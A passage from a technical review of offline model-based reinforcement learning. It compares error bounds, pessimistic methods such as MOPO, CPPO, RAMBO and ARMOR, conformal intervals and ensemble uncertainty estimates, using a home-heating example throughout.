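| 10,000 | 0.063 | 6.2 |
| 384,000 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| 38 million | 0.0010 | 0.1 |

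With 10,000 visits to every state-action pair, or 4 million records, the penalty is still six times the largest possible reward. Every policy's penalised return is then at most −519, although true returns are never negative. Reducing the penalty to a tenth of the largest reward takes about 38 million visits to every pair, or 15 billion records.

The 38 million is mainly due to the long horizon. If the owner knew in advance that each state-action pair could lead to only five particular next states, it would fall to about 6 million. At γ = 0.9, it would fall to about 320,000 even with all 100 next states possible.

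The inequality also assumes that n is fixed in advance, but in a log the number of visits to a pair depends on what happened earlier. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) handles this by treating the next states for each pair as an infinite list drawn beforehand, with the nth entry revealed at the nth visit. A union bound over all visit counts then covers whatever count occurs. For 4 million records, this raises the limit at 10,000 visits from 0.063 to about 0.068. At a pair with no visits, the limit allows every distribution.

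### Bounding the error in value

A total variation bound covers every possible value function, including ones that no planner would use. For a single function V with values between 0 and 100, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to the average of V over the recorded next states, so the factor 2^S disappears. In the same example, the penalty at 10,000 visits drops from 6.2 to 2.2, and the number of visits to each pair needed for a penalty of 0.1 drops from 38 million to 4.7 million.

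However, V must not depend on the data. MOPO's proof uses the value function of every policy, and the example has 4^100 deterministic policies. A union bound over all of them would be looser than the one over 2^100 sets of states. The improvement therefore applies only to algorithms that need the bound for few value functions.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse such an algorithm, called pessimistic value iteration. It treats tasks that last H steps and works backwards from the last. At step h, it already has an estimate V̂ₕ₊₁ of the value from the next step onwards. It uses the data to estimate the backup of V̂ₕ₊₁, which is the expected reward plus the expected value of V̂ₕ₊₁ at the next state. It then subtracts a penalty Γₕ(s,a) and picks the action with the highest result. The penalty is a ξ-uncertainty quantifier if, with probability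 at least 1 − ξ over the draw of the dataset,

| estimated backup − true backup | ≤ Γₕ(s,a) for every s, a and h

This condition still covers every state-action pair, as admissibility does, but it concerns only one value function per step.

Jin and colleagues use this condition to prove a suboptimality bound. The same condition gives a lower bound on return, by induction. Suppose that, in every state, V̂ₕ₊₁ is at most the true value of the learned policy from step h + 1 onwards. This holds after the last step, where both are 0. The estimated backup minus Γₕ is at most the true backup of V̂ₕ₊₁, which is at most the true value of taking the action and then following the learned policy. V̂ₕ is therefore also a lower bound, and the argument repeats back to the first step. The algorithm raises negative estimates to 0, which keeps the bound valid because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

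The result covers only the policy that the algorithm returns, whereas MOPO's bound covers all policies. This is enough because Γₕ already limits the error of every action before the algorithm chooses among them. The returned policy's loss relative to the optimal policy is at most twice the sum of Γₕ along the optimal policy's path in the real environment, so poor data elsewhere does not weaken the bound.

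The data must satisfy a condition that the paper calls compliance. Given the recorded state and action, the reward and next state must come from the MDP and depend on nothing else in the history. The experimenter may choose actions in any way, even in response to earlier results. Hidden causes can break the condition. If the residents switched the boiler off only on evenings when they lit a wood stove, and the log omits the stove, the house appears to stay warm without heating. More records would make the wrong estimate look more certain. The count-based bound has the same weakness.

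For large state spaces, the paper turns to linear MDPs. A known function φ describes each pair by d numbers, called features, and the transition probabilities and expected rewards are linear in them. The penalty is

Γₕ(s,a) = β √( φᵀ Λₕ⁻¹ φ ), with Λₕ = I + Σ φφᵀ

where φ is evaluated at (s,a), the sum runs over the pairs recorded at step h and β is a constant times dH, times the square root of a logarithm. If φ merely labels each pair, the square root equals 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of visits at that step, so the penalty again depends on counts. With fewer features than pairs, records of one pair reduce the uncertainty about others.

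Suppose that in a given state, a boiler setting x between 0 (off) and 1 (full power) has the features (1 − x, x). The log has 99 records at each extreme and none in between. The penalty is 0.1β at the two recorded settings but only 0.07β at half power. It is lower there because, under the linearity assumption, running the boiler at half power is equivalent to tossing a coin between off and full power. The house would then be either cold or hot an hour later, while a real boiler would probably leave it lukewarm. Better features could represent that, but the log contains no data that would show these features are wrong.

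Jin and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, no algorithm can improve on the suboptimality bound by more than a factor of order β, so the bound's dependence on the horizon and the number of features could still be improved.

### How many records the sharper theory needs

Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, close this gap for finite MDPs, up to a logarithmic factor. Their penalty depends on the variance of the next state's estimated value instead of its range. If those values have a standard deviation of 5 on a scale from 0 to 100, an average over 10,000 visits has a standard error of 0.05. A penalty based on the range has to allow for the worst case, a standard deviation of 50, which gives a standard error of 0.5.

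With this penalty, the number of records needed to find a policy within ε of the optimum is of the order of

S C*/[(1 − γ)³ ε²]

up to the logarithmic factor. C* measures how much more often the optimal policy visits a state-action pair than the dataset does, with a cap on how much very frequent visits count. An earlier analysis of a similar algorithm had (1 − γ)⁵ in place of (1 − γ)³, which is 10,000 times worse at γ = 0.99. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on the new rate. The proof also lets the algorithm reuse the whole dataset in every round of planning, where the earlier one needed fresh records each time.

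In the example with 400 equally common pairs, C* is 4. For ε = 10, on a scale of returns from 0 to 100, the formula gives 4 million records, or 10,000 visits to each pair. MOPO's count-based bound was useless with the same amount of data. The required number of records can even be smaller than the number of transition probabilities in the model, so an algorithm can find a good policy with too little data to estimate the dynamics reliably. A small total variation error at every pair is sufficient for a guarantee but not necessary.

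However, the formula leaves out a constant. The paper proves that certain values are sufficient and describes them as conservative. They multiply the requirement by about 3 million before the logarithmic factor is included, so the example needs nearly 6 × 10¹⁴ records. With the same constants, the penalty at 10,000 visits is at least 68 per step, eleven times that of the crude count-based bound. The sharper theory settles how the data requirement grows with the horizon, but it does not yet give an owner with 4 million records a useful guarantee. Its main theorem also bounds only the learned policy's loss relative to the optimum, not its return.

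### Continuous states

If a dataset records temperatures to several decimal places, almost every state-action pair occurs once or never. The number of states is infinite, which makes the logarithm in the count-based bound infinite too. Any useful bound on the model's error at an unrecorded pair must come from assuming that nearby pairs behave similarly.

The simplest such assumption is a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics. Suppose the house is deterministic, and both the true next temperature and the model's prediction change by at most 0.5 degrees per degree of outdoor temperature. The coldest recorded night was −5 degrees, and the model was wrong by 0.1 degrees that night. At −15 degrees, its error is at most 0.1 + (0.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 10.1 degrees. This bound is valid but weak. If the heating ices up below −10 degrees and the indoor temperature then falls by 3 degrees for each degree the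 outdoor temperature drops, the error exceeds 12 degrees and the bound is false.

A finite dataset can show that a proposed Lipschitz constant is too small, if two records imply a steeper slope, but it can't confirm that the constant is large enough, because the function may change more steeply between records. Denser data would shrink the gaps, but the number of records required grows exponentially with the number of variables. If 14 numbers describe the state and action, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, it takes 10¹⁴ records to have one within 0.05 of every possible state-action pair in each coordinate.

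Kernel methods, including Gaussian processes, make a similar but more flexible assumption. A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random, with correlated values at similar inputs, and its uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Jin and colleagues extend their algorithm to this setting, using a penalty proportional to a Gaussian process's standard deviation. They prove that this penalty bounds the error if the true backup of every bounded value function lies in the kernel's function space and has norm at most R_Q·H.

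The norm measures how rough a function is, so R_Q has the same role as the Lipschitz constant. The multiplier in front of the standard deviation grows with R_Q. If the user's guess for R_Q is too low, the penalty may be too small, and the data cannot show that the guess was high enough. The algorithm also splits the dataset into H parts and uses one part per step, which keeps each step's value function independent of the data used to back it up.

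### Gaussian models of deterministic systems

Total variation also has a problem with continuous states that better data cannot fix. The simulated robots in D4RL are deterministic, but neural-network models usually predict a Gaussian distribution over next states, which gives any single state probability 0. The total variation distance between the true and predicted distributions is therefore 1 at every state-action pair, no matter how accurate and narrow the Gaussian is.

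The only admissible estimator is then u = 1 everywhere. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, MOPO subtracts 99 from the reward at every step, which lowers every policy's return by 9,900 and leaves the ranking of policies the same as with no penalty. MOReL's detector would mark every pair as unknown for any α below 1, so every rollout would stop at its first step.

Randomness in the environment makes total variation less extreme. Suppose the true next temperature has a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the model gets the standard deviation right but the mean wrong by 0.1 degrees. The total variation distance is then 0.04, which still gives a penalty of about 4 per step. For a penalty of 0.1, the mean would have to be right to within 0.0025 degrees.

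The Wasserstein distance works much better because it shrinks with the prediction's error and spread. For a deterministic next temperature and a Gaussian prediction whose mean is off by m, with standard deviation σ, the distance is at most |m| + 0.8σ. If both are 0.1 degrees, it is at most 0.18 degrees. However, λ now contains the Lipschitz constant L_v of the value function, which Yu and colleagues regard as generally impossible to verify offline.

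A short calculation shows when a finite L_v follows from simpler conditions. Suppose the reward changes by at most L_r per unit of distance between states, and one step under the policy multiplies the distance between two nearby states by at most L. The values of two states then differ, per unit of distance, by at most

L_r (1 + γL + γ²L² + …) = L_r/(1 − γL)

provided γL is below 1. At γ = 0.99, L = 0.9 gives about 9L_r and L = 1 gives 100L_r. At L = 1.02, the sum is infinite and the argument gives no limit. A legged robot about to fall is a system of that kind, since a small difference in its lean decides whether it recovers.

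Whether a value function is Lipschitz depends on the policy as well as the environment. A thermostat that switches off at exactly 18 degrees acts differently at 17.99 and 18.01 degrees, so its value function can jump there and have no Lipschitz constant. MOPO's theorem requires a single constant that holds for every policy, so the Wasserstein version also needs a restriction to sufficiently smooth policies. The dataset alone can't justify the restriction or the constant, but someone who knows the physics well might be able to justify both.

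### Intervals that assume nothing about the distribution

Conformal prediction needs no smoothness assumptions. Its split form trains a model on one part of the data and measures the model's errors on the rest, the calibration set. To get a 95 per cent interval, the user picks a threshold that just exceeds 95 per cent of the calibration errors and extends the interval that far above and below each new prediction. The guarantee holds for any model, distribution and sample size, provided the calibration data and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution.

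This guarantee holds on average over inputs, not necessarily at each input. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, call the first property marginal coverage and the second conditional coverage. With 95 per cent marginal coverage, a doctor's predictions could be wrong for every patient under 25, provided they were right often enough for everyone else. Likewise, if freezing nights make up 4 per cent of the heating log, the intervals could miss on all of them. Optimising a policy in the model may steer it towards exactly those nights. If the policy visits some state-action pairs 20 times as often as they occur in the data, a miss rate of 5 per cent on the data permits a miss rate of 100 per cent for the policy.

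Conditional coverage would solve this problem, but Barber and colleagues restate an earlier theorem showing that any method that guarantees it for all distributions must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input whose exact value has probability zero. Without a smoothness assumption, the outcome at that exact input could always differ from the outcomes at nearby inputs.

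They also show that a weaker goal is nearly as hard. Suppose the intervals must cover 95 per cent of outcomes within every group of inputs that makes up at least a tenth of the population. One obvious solution is to require 99.5 per cent coverage overall, because even if every miss fell in one such group, that group's miss rate would be at most 5 per cent. Their main theorem is that no method can do essentially better when the inputs are continuous. For groups as small as a thousandth of the population, the same solution requires 99.995 per cent coverage, and split conformal prediction then gives infinite intervals unless the calibration set has at least 19,999 cases.

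Useful intervals are possible if the user specifies a collection of groups in advance. The collection must be simple relative to the amount of data, for example all balls in a low-dimensional space. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) surveys other relaxations. In offline reinforcement learning, the relevant group is the set of state-action pairs that the learned policy visits. This set isn't known until training ends, and its shape can be as complicated as the policy.

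Even with perfect conditional coverage, an interval isn't an admissible error estimator, because it contains the next state only most of the time, while u must bound the error in the next state's whole distribution. If 5 per cent of outcomes fall outside the interval and any of them could be disastrous, those outcomes alone justify a penalty of about 5 per step at γ = 0.99, plus whatever the interval's width requires.

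### Conformal methods for learned dynamics

Work from 2025 and 2026 applies conformal prediction to control, mostly with some form of average coverage. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) puts intervals around a learned dynamics model. It calibrates a single error score for the entire trajectory because a union bound would be wasteful, requiring 99.95 per cent coverage at each step to guarantee 95 per cent over 100 steps. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) bounds the gap between planned and true trajectories for a new planning problem from the same distribution as the calibration problems. In both papers, coverage is an average over trajectories or problems like those used for calibration, but trajectories of a newly optimised heating policy are generally not exchangeable with those of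 the old thermostat.

*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) notes that dynamical time series easily violate exchangeability. It uses adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the prediction intervals as new outcomes arrive and controls the long-run share of outcomes that fall outside them. *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines the same technique with an approximate Gaussian process. Both methods need new observations from the real system, which an offline agent doesn't have.

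*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) works offline, but without a dynamics model. It trains several value functions and measures how far each recorded state's estimated value is from the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The conformal threshold covers a chosen share of these errors on calibration transitions, which is again marginal coverage. The algorithm then divides the disagreement between the value functions by this threshold to decide how pessimistic to be at each state. This makes disagreement comparable across tasks, but doesn't make it an upper bound on the error at any state. Upadhyay describes the threshold as a scale factor "rather than a per-state conformal guarantee", and notes that the coverage holds when the threshold is computed, not throughout training.

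The rescaling may help in practice. UNIQ averaged 85.2 over nine D4RL datasets, while IQL, the method it extends, averaged 81.6. On one hopping-robot dataset, removing the calibration lowered the score from 59.3 to 16.1. But that comparison used a single training run, and the full method averaged 101.6 over three runs on the same dataset, so much of the difference may be due to chance.

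## Can a guarantee be proved without bounding the error at every point?

Instead of fitting one model and limiting its error at each state-action pair, an algorithm can keep every model that fits the data well and value each policy by the worst of them. Let K be the set of models it keeps, and J_M(π) the return of policy π in model M. The pessimistic value is

L(π) = the smallest J_M(π) over all models M in K

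The proof that this is a lower bound takes two lines:

1. If the true dynamics are in K, then J(π) is one of the values J_M(π).
2. The smallest of these values is at most J(π), so L(π) ≤ J(π).

K does not depend on the policy, so the bound holds for all policies at once.

The heat pump that works with probability 0.4 has a true return of 3.6. Suppose its owner has records of 50 identical pumps, 25 of which happened to work, and considers 101 models, with success probabilities of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The best-fitting model has probability 0.5 and predicts a return of 4.5, which is too high. Under the rule described below, K contains every probability from 0.25 to 0.75, so L is 9 × 0.25 = 2.25. With 5,000 records and 2,000 successes, the lowest probability in K is 0.38 and L rises to 3.42. With no records, all 101 models fit equally well, so L is 0, which is correct but useless.

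### Which models to keep

*Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) turns this idea into an algorithm called CPPO, which selects a set K from a class of candidate models. In one version, K contains the candidates whose likelihood, the probability they give to the recorded next states, is close enough to the highest in the class. In another, K contains the candidates whose squared total variation distance from the best-fitting model, averaged over the dataset, is at most a threshold ξ. Both versions have the same guarantee, but the likelihood is generally easier to compute.

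How close is close enough? Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, for a class of N models that contains the truth, the true dynamics satisfy

log(highest likelihood in the class) − log(likelihood of the truth) ≤ log(N/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Take any candidate and divide its likelihood by that of the truth. Averaged over the datasets that the true environment could produce, this ratio is at most 1, because weighting by the true probability cancels the denominator and leaves only the candidate's own probabilities, which sum to at most 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 exceeds N/δ with probability at most δ/N. Adding up this probability over all N candidates gives δ. In the example, N is 101 and δ is 0.05, so K contains the models whose log-likelihood is within 7.6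 of the best.

For an infinite class, Uehara and Sun replace N with the number of narrow bands needed to enclose every model in it.

### What coverage adds

The lower bound requires no coverage at all. Coverage matters for the suboptimality bound, since it limits how far L lies below the true return of a comparison policy π'. Uehara and Sun measure it with a coefficient that depends on the model class:

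C(π') = the largest ratio, over all models in the class, of the model's mean squared error on the pairs π' visits to its mean squared error on the data

The errors are total variation distances from the true dynamics. C(π') is at most the largest ratio of how often π' visits a pair to how often the data contain it, and it can be far smaller. Suppose the data contain only mild nights and π' is for freezing ones, so the ratio of frequencies is infinite. If every candidate's error on mild nights is half its error on freezing nights, C(π') is only 4. But if some candidate is right about mild nights and wrong about freezing ones, C(π') is infinite.

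For rewards between 0 and 1, the policy π̂ that maximises L then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every comparison policy,

J(π') − J(π̂) ≤ [c/(1 − γ)²] · √[ C(π') log(c'N/δ)/n ]

where n is the number of records, and c and c' are constants that the paper leaves unspecified. As in MOPO's suboptimality bound, pessimism leaves only the gap at π', J(π') − L(π'). The simulation lemma limits this gap to 1/(1 − γ)² times the average error of the worst model along the path of π'. That average is at most the square root of the mean squared error, which C(π') converts into an error on the data. Finally, any model whose likelihood is close to the best has a mean squared error on the data of order log(N/δ)/n.

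If γ = 0.99, C(π') = 10, δ = 0.05, there are a million candidate models and both constants equal 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 100 takes about 170 million records. For finite MDPs, where the class can contain every possible transition table, the required number of records grows as S²A/(1 − γ)⁴. In the sharper analysis by Li and colleagues, it grows as S/(1 − γ)³. With 100 states, four actions and the same γ, the two differ by a factor of 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, CPPO also applies to large or continuous state spaces, provided that the class contains the true model.

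### What replaces admissibility

Realisability is the assumption that the model class K contains the true dynamics. It replaces MOPO's assumption that an admissible error estimator u is available, but it still implies an error bound at every state-action pair, because the largest total variation distance at (s,a) between the fitted model and any model in K is an admissible u(s,a).

The worst-model value L(π) is also at least as tight a lower bound as MOPO's penalised value with this u. Every model in K is within u of the fitted model, so MOPO's theorem applies with any of them as the true environment. The penalised value is therefore at most J_M(π) for every M in K, and so at most L(π). The gap can be large, for example when the fitted model may be wrong on either of two predictions but no model in K differs from it on both, because MOPO still subtracts a penalty for both.

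Data can count against realisability but can't establish it. If a richer class predicts held-out records much better, the original class is probably wrong. But two environments that agree on every recorded pair produce the same log with the same probability, so no test on that log can distinguish them, and the class may contain only one. Suppose that in every candidate a house loses heat in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, while the real heating ices up below −10 degrees. The class fits a log of mild nights perfectly. As the log grows, K shrinks around a single rate of heat loss, and the bound for a night at −15 degrees gets tighter and becomes false.

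Yang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection*, show that a model's accuracy on held-out data is a poor guide to its accuracy where the policy goes. They trained 150 candidate models with MOPO and compared ways of choosing among them. For a walking robot, the best model led to a policy with a total reward of 4,002, while the model chosen by validation error led to one with 39. For a hopping robot, the figures were 2,073 and 821. The experiment measured the quality of policies, not whether any model class contained the true dynamics. Their remedy is to test some of the policies in the real environment, which a strictly offline agent cannot do.

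A larger model class is more likely to contain the true model, and adding models can never remove it. Uehara and Sun contrast this with Bellman completeness, a condition behind many model-free guarantees. It requires every Bellman backup of a function in the class to stay in the class, so adding functions can break it. They also note that realisability of a model is usually considered a stronger assumption than realisability of a value function. Adding models can still lower L. Multiplying the number of models by a thousand adds only 6.9 to log N, but the new models may differ in their predictions for unrecorded pairs, which raises C(π'). If the class allows anything to happen outside the data, the worst model sends every unrecorded pair to the worst state available, much as MOReL sends unknown pairs to HALT.

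Bhardwaj and colleagues expect the guarantees to hold with an added error term if the class contains only a good approximation of the true dynamics. They conjecture that a small total variation distance may not be enough, because a model that gives a recorded outcome almost no probability has an extremely low log-likelihood. They suggest requiring the log-probabilities of some model in the class to be within ε of the true ones for every state, action and next state. This again bounds the error at every point, but for the best model in the class instead of the fitted one. With ε = 0.01, the total variation distance can be about 0.005, which at γ = 0.99 can change a return by 33 on a scale from 0 to 100.

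### RAMBO

Searching a large class for the worst model is difficult, and Uehara and Sun do not give a practical way to do it with neural networks. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, approximate the search by adversarial training. Their algorithm, RAMBO, first fits a model to the data in the usual way. It then alternates between improving the policy in the model and changing the model to make the policy do worse. The model minimises

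λ × (value of the policy in the model) − (average log-likelihood of the data)

To lower the value, each update makes a simulated outcome less probable if it was better than the critic's estimate, and more probable if it was worse. The likelihood term keeps the model fitted to the data where there are data. Elsewhere, only the value-lowering term acts on the model directly.

Rigter and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that, with high probability, the value in the worst model is a lower bound on the true return. The result concerns an exact minimum over a set of models defined by total variation, and it requires ξ to be large enough for that set to contain the true model. RAMBO departs from this by using the likelihood instead of total variation and a fixed λ instead of a threshold. Its rollouts last two or five steps, and a learned critic estimates the rest of the return. It also updates the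 model with a limited number of gradient steps, which may not reach the minimum.

A search that stops before finding the worst model in K may give a value above L(π), and possibly above J(π), in which case the value is not a lower bound. In the example with 50 records, a search that started at a success probability of 0.5 and stopped at 0.45 would give a return of 4.05, although K extends down to 0.25 and the true return is 3.6. Rigter and colleagues observe that RAMBO's values start out optimistic and gradually become pessimistic. They consider this an advantage because the policy is less likely to get stuck in a poor local optimum, but the values are not lower bounds until the model has become pessimistic enough.

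Like other Gaussian models, RAMBO's has a total variation distance of 1 from the true dynamics at every state-action pair on D4RL's deterministic robot tasks. The set in Proposition 1 therefore contains the true dynamics only if ξ is at least 1, and it then contains every possible model.

The experiments show that adversarial training helps, but they don't test the bound. RAMBO's scores on twelve locomotion datasets totaled 826, compared with 694 without the adversarial term. However, Rigter and colleagues tried three settings for each dataset, including one with λ = 0, and reported the best. On 8 of 18 datasets, the best setting was λ = 0, which trains the model without the adversarial term and so gives no basis for calling the value pessimistic.

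### ARMOR

ARMOR, the method of Bhardwaj and colleagues, applies the worst case to a difference. The user supplies a reference policy π_ref, such as the controller now in use, and the algorithm chooses the policy that maximises

the smallest J_M(π) − J_M(π_ref) over all models M in K

The reference policy π_ref scores exactly 0 in every model, so the maximiser π̂ scores at least 0 in its worst-case model. If K contains the true model, then J(π̂) ≥ J(π_ref). The proof assumes realisability and a policy class that includes π_ref, but it requires no data about what π_ref does. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only the behaviour policy.

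Comparing the policies' returns within each model helps when an uncertainty affects both policies. Suppose K contains two models, one with a mild winter and one with a harsh winter. The old thermostat has a return of 6 in the mild winter and 2 in the harsh one, while the new policy has returns of 7 and 3. The new policy's worst-case return is 3, which does not show that it is better than a thermostat whose return might be 6. But the worst-case difference between their returns is 1, so the new policy is better in both models.

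The guarantee holds for every value of the pessimism parameter α, the allowed loss of fit, above a threshold of order log(N/δ). Too large an α can't make π̂ worse than π_ref, though it may leave π̂ no better. This tolerance is valuable because an offline user can't tune α by trial. A second theorem shows that, with α at the right size, π̂ also competes with any policy that the data cover, provided the data also cover π_ref. However, the guarantee of safe improvement gives a lower bound on return only if the user knows J(π_ref) or a lower bound on it, for instance from long experience with the old thermostat.

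Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate the method with five cells in a row. The agent starts in the middle, and the reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. The data contain only moves to the left, while the reference policy π_ref always moves right. An ordinary pessimistic method goes left. ARMOR follows the reference policy, because in some model that fits the data, going right leads to a reward and any other choice would do worse than the reference. It would also go right if the right end had no reward, since the guarantee is only to match the reference. They also prove that if π_ref is optimal in any one model in K, however optimistic that model is, ARMOR cannot guarantee an improvement on π_ref.

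The implementation of ARMOR replaces the limit on α with fixed weights and trains one neural-network model as an adversary to the policy. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement guarantee fails if this adversary is far from the true minimum. They tested ARMOR on 14 datasets, using a reference policy that imitated an expert and took actions outside the data. ARMOR was no worse than the reference on any of the 14 and clearly better on 5. "No worse" meant that the confidence intervals overlapped, which is a lenient criterion when results vary between runs. ARMOR also learned its policy as a correction added to the reference, with a very low learning rate, so the policy may have stayed close to the reference for reasons other than the adversary.

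### Robust formulations and recent theory

The worst case can also cover changes in the environment after the data were collected, such as new windows in the house. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes the worst case twice, over the models that fit the data and over a set of altered environments around each. Its suboptimality bound assumes a robust version of partial coverage, which reduces to the ordinary version if the environment can't change. *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (2023) applies robust learning to distribution shift and partial coverage. Many robust methods use rectangular sets, which give each state-action pair its own range of possible transitions. A planner can then find the worst case one pair at a time, but the set contains the true environment only if every pair's range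 contains the true transitions, so the error must still be bounded at every pair.

Theory has made more progress on coverage. The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that guarantees without pessimism require data that cover every policy, a condition that can fail in practice and sometimes restricts the possible dynamics. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) extends work that requires coverage of only the comparison policy to data that record only an outcome or a preference for a whole trajectory, and warns that some such problems may be statistically intractable. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) studies methods that approximate the optimal value function instead of the dynamics. Weaker coverage conditions improve suboptimality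 bounds but do not help the worst-model lower bound, which requires realisability rather than coverage.

The table compares the assumptions. "Data" means the fixed dataset alone, and the guarantees that rest on sampled data hold with high probability.

| Approach | What must be true | Can the data test it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | u is at least the model's error at every pair | Counts can supply a valid u if states are finite; otherwise no | Lower bound for every policy |
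| MOReL | The model's error is at most α at every pair marked known | As for MOPO | Lower bound for every policy, up to a stated slack |
| COMBO | β outweighs the total error, and the model agrees closely enough with the records | Agreement in part; total error no | Lower bound on average over starting states |
| Pessimistic value iteration (Jin and colleagues) | The penalty covers the error of one backup per step | Counts suffice if states are finite; otherwise it rests on assumed structure | Lower bound for the learned policy, and a suboptimality bound |
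| CPPO (Uehara and Sun) | The class contains the truth; for the suboptimality bound, the data also cover the comparison policy | Data can count against the class but not confirm it | Lower bound for every policy, and a suboptimality bound |
| RAMBO (Rigter and colleagues) | The set contains the truth, and training finds the worst model in it | A worse model that fits would show that training failed; not finding one proves nothing | Lower bound for the exact solution; none proved for the trained networks |
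| ARMOR (Bhardwaj and colleagues) | As for RAMBO, and the policy class includes the reference policy | The policy class can be checked by design; the rest as for RAMBO | Return at least that of the reference policy, for every large enough α |
| Double pessimism | The class contains the truth, the data give robust partial coverage, and later changes stay within the chosen set | No | Suboptimality bound for the worst allowed environment |

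## Do neural-network ensembles bound the true model error?

MOPO and MOReL assume a bound on the model's error, but their implementations only estimate that error, using an ensemble of neural networks trained separately on the same data. The networks start from different random weights and may train on different resamplings of the data, so their predictions differ somewhat.

Each network in the ensemble predicts a normal distribution over next states. Suppose four networks predict the indoor temperature an hour ahead on a night when it is −15 degrees outside. Their means are 17.7, 18.0, 18.0 and 18.3 degrees, and their standard deviations are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. There are three common ways to turn these numbers into an error estimate.

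| Estimator | Value here | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.2 | The noise that the networks predict |
| Largest distance between two means (MOReL) | 0.6 | The disagreement between the networks |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.25 | Predicted noise and disagreement together |

The ensemble standard deviation is the standard deviation of the four bell curves pooled into one distribution. Its square is the average variance of the curves plus the variance of their means, here 0.0175 + 0.045 = 0.0625.

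If the heating ices up and the house is at 12 degrees, the average prediction is 6 degrees too high, and all three estimates are at most a tenth of that error.

### What MOPO's estimator measures

MOPO's estimator uses the standard deviations that each network predicts, not the disagreement between networks. It combines each network's standard deviations across the state variables into a single number and keeps the largest. Later papers often describe it differently. For example, Benechehab and colleagues write in their review of earlier work that MOPO relies on disagreement between ensemble members, although they give the correct formula two pages later.

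Predicted noise can reflect the model's error even for the D4RL robots, which are deterministic. Training maximizes the likelihood of the records, which is highest when the predicted standard deviation matches the typical size of the network's errors, whatever their cause. If a network is typically off by about 0.3 degrees on mild nights, it learns to predict a standard deviation of about 0.3 degrees for them. But on nights colder than any in the log, the predicted standard deviation is an extrapolation, just like the predicted temperature.

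Yu and colleagues wanted an error estimate that reflected both the randomness of the environment and the lack of data, and they chose the largest value in the ensemble to be cautious. Using the average instead made little difference in a test with three runs per version. They acknowledge that the estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees". They recommend a larger λ where it underestimates the error and a smaller one where it overestimates it, but an offline user has no direct way to tell whether the estimate is too low or too high.

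### Correlation, calibration and upper bounds

Tests of these estimators can measure three separate properties. An estimate is correlated with the error if it tends to be larger where the error is larger. It is calibrated on average if it has the right size on average over some set of cases. It is an upper bound, which MOPO's theorem requires, if it is at least as large as the error in every case.

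| Estimates | Correlation with the error | Average (true average 2.5) | Nights when the error exceeds the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | Perfect | 0.25 | 4 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | Perfectly reversed | 2.5 | 2 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | None | 4 | 0 |

Multiplying the first row by ten would make it an upper bound, and a large λ can do the same for MOPO. But the multiplier must be at least the largest ratio of error to estimate at any state-action pair, which a correlation coefficient does not measure. If the estimate is half the error at 99 per cent of pairs and a fiftieth of it at the rest, the multiplier must be 50, which makes the penalty 25 times larger than necessary at the 99 per cent.

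Calibrated uncertainty estimates don't bound the error either. If the errors in one variable follow a normal distribution with the predicted standard deviation, 32 per cent of them exceed it in magnitude. With ten independent variables of equal spread, the total error exceeds the combined standard deviation 44 per cent of the time.

Most of the studies below that compare estimates with a true error measure that error as the distance between the predicted and true next states. They do not use total variation, which is always 1 for Gaussian models of these robots. The distance corresponds to the Wasserstein version of MOPO's theorem, which also requires a Lipschitz constant for the value function.

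### Replacing the estimate with the true error

Yu and colleagues used a simulator to compute the model's true error on two tasks, then used that error as the penalty to indicate the best that MOPO could achieve with a better estimator. They also tried no penalty and a penalty based on disagreement, measured as the largest distance between a network's mean and the ensemble's average. The table gives average returns over six runs, with standard deviations.

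| Penalty | Running, varied data | Jumping, data from running | Running at an angle, data from running straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 ± 35 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| Disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| True error | 6,984 ± 148 | 3,819 ± 136 | not available |
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |

Replacing MOPO's uncertainty estimate with the true error raised the score by 9 per cent on the first task and lowered it by 5 per cent on the second. Yu and colleagues infer from the small gap that their estimate works in practice. But the first task is a weak test, because MOPO did no better there than the version without a penalty. On the second, a jumping task, the unpenalised runs varied too widely for their average to be informative. MBPO, which also has no penalty, averaged 2,971 on that task over three runs.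 The clearest evidence that the penalty helps comes from the third task, where Yu and colleagues could not obtain the true error for comparison.

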